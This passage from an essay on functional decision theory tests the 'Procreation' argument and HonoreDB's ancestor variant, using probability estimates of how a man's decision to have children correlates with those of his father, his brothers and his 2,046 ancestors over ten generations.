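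He can't estimate r by checking how often men make the same choice as their fathers. Every man's father had a child, so the rate of agreement is the proportion of sons who have children. If 95% of men became fathers, sons would match their fathers 95% of the time even if nothing connected their decisions.

Comparing brothers would be more informative. Suppose 90% of men have children, and brothers make the same choice 95% of the time. Two unrelated men would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a fraction s of brothers always agree because they share a decision function, and the rest agree only as often as unrelated men, then s + (1 − s) × 0.82 = 0.95, so s is about 0.72. Even if fathers and sons were linked this closely, r would be too low for FDT to recommend having the child. The estimate of s is also generous, because brothers share genes and an upbringing, which could explain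 all of the extra agreement.

HonoreDB's argument has one advantage over Procreation because a person has many more ancestors than parents. If any one of them had stayed childless, he wouldn't exist. Ignoring marriages between relatives, he has 2,046 ancestors over the past ten generations. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of facing the same choice and reasoning as he does, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.999^2046, or about 87%. With an eleventh generation it rises to 98%, and FDT recommends having the child.

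As a result, the objection that our ancestors never considered the argument becomes much more important. The 0.1% figure was a guess about a recent father. Many earlier people had no reliable way to avoid having children, and probably very few of those who had one asked what their decision implied about their own parents. If the chance for each ancestor was one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of the 2,046 fits the description is only about 2%.
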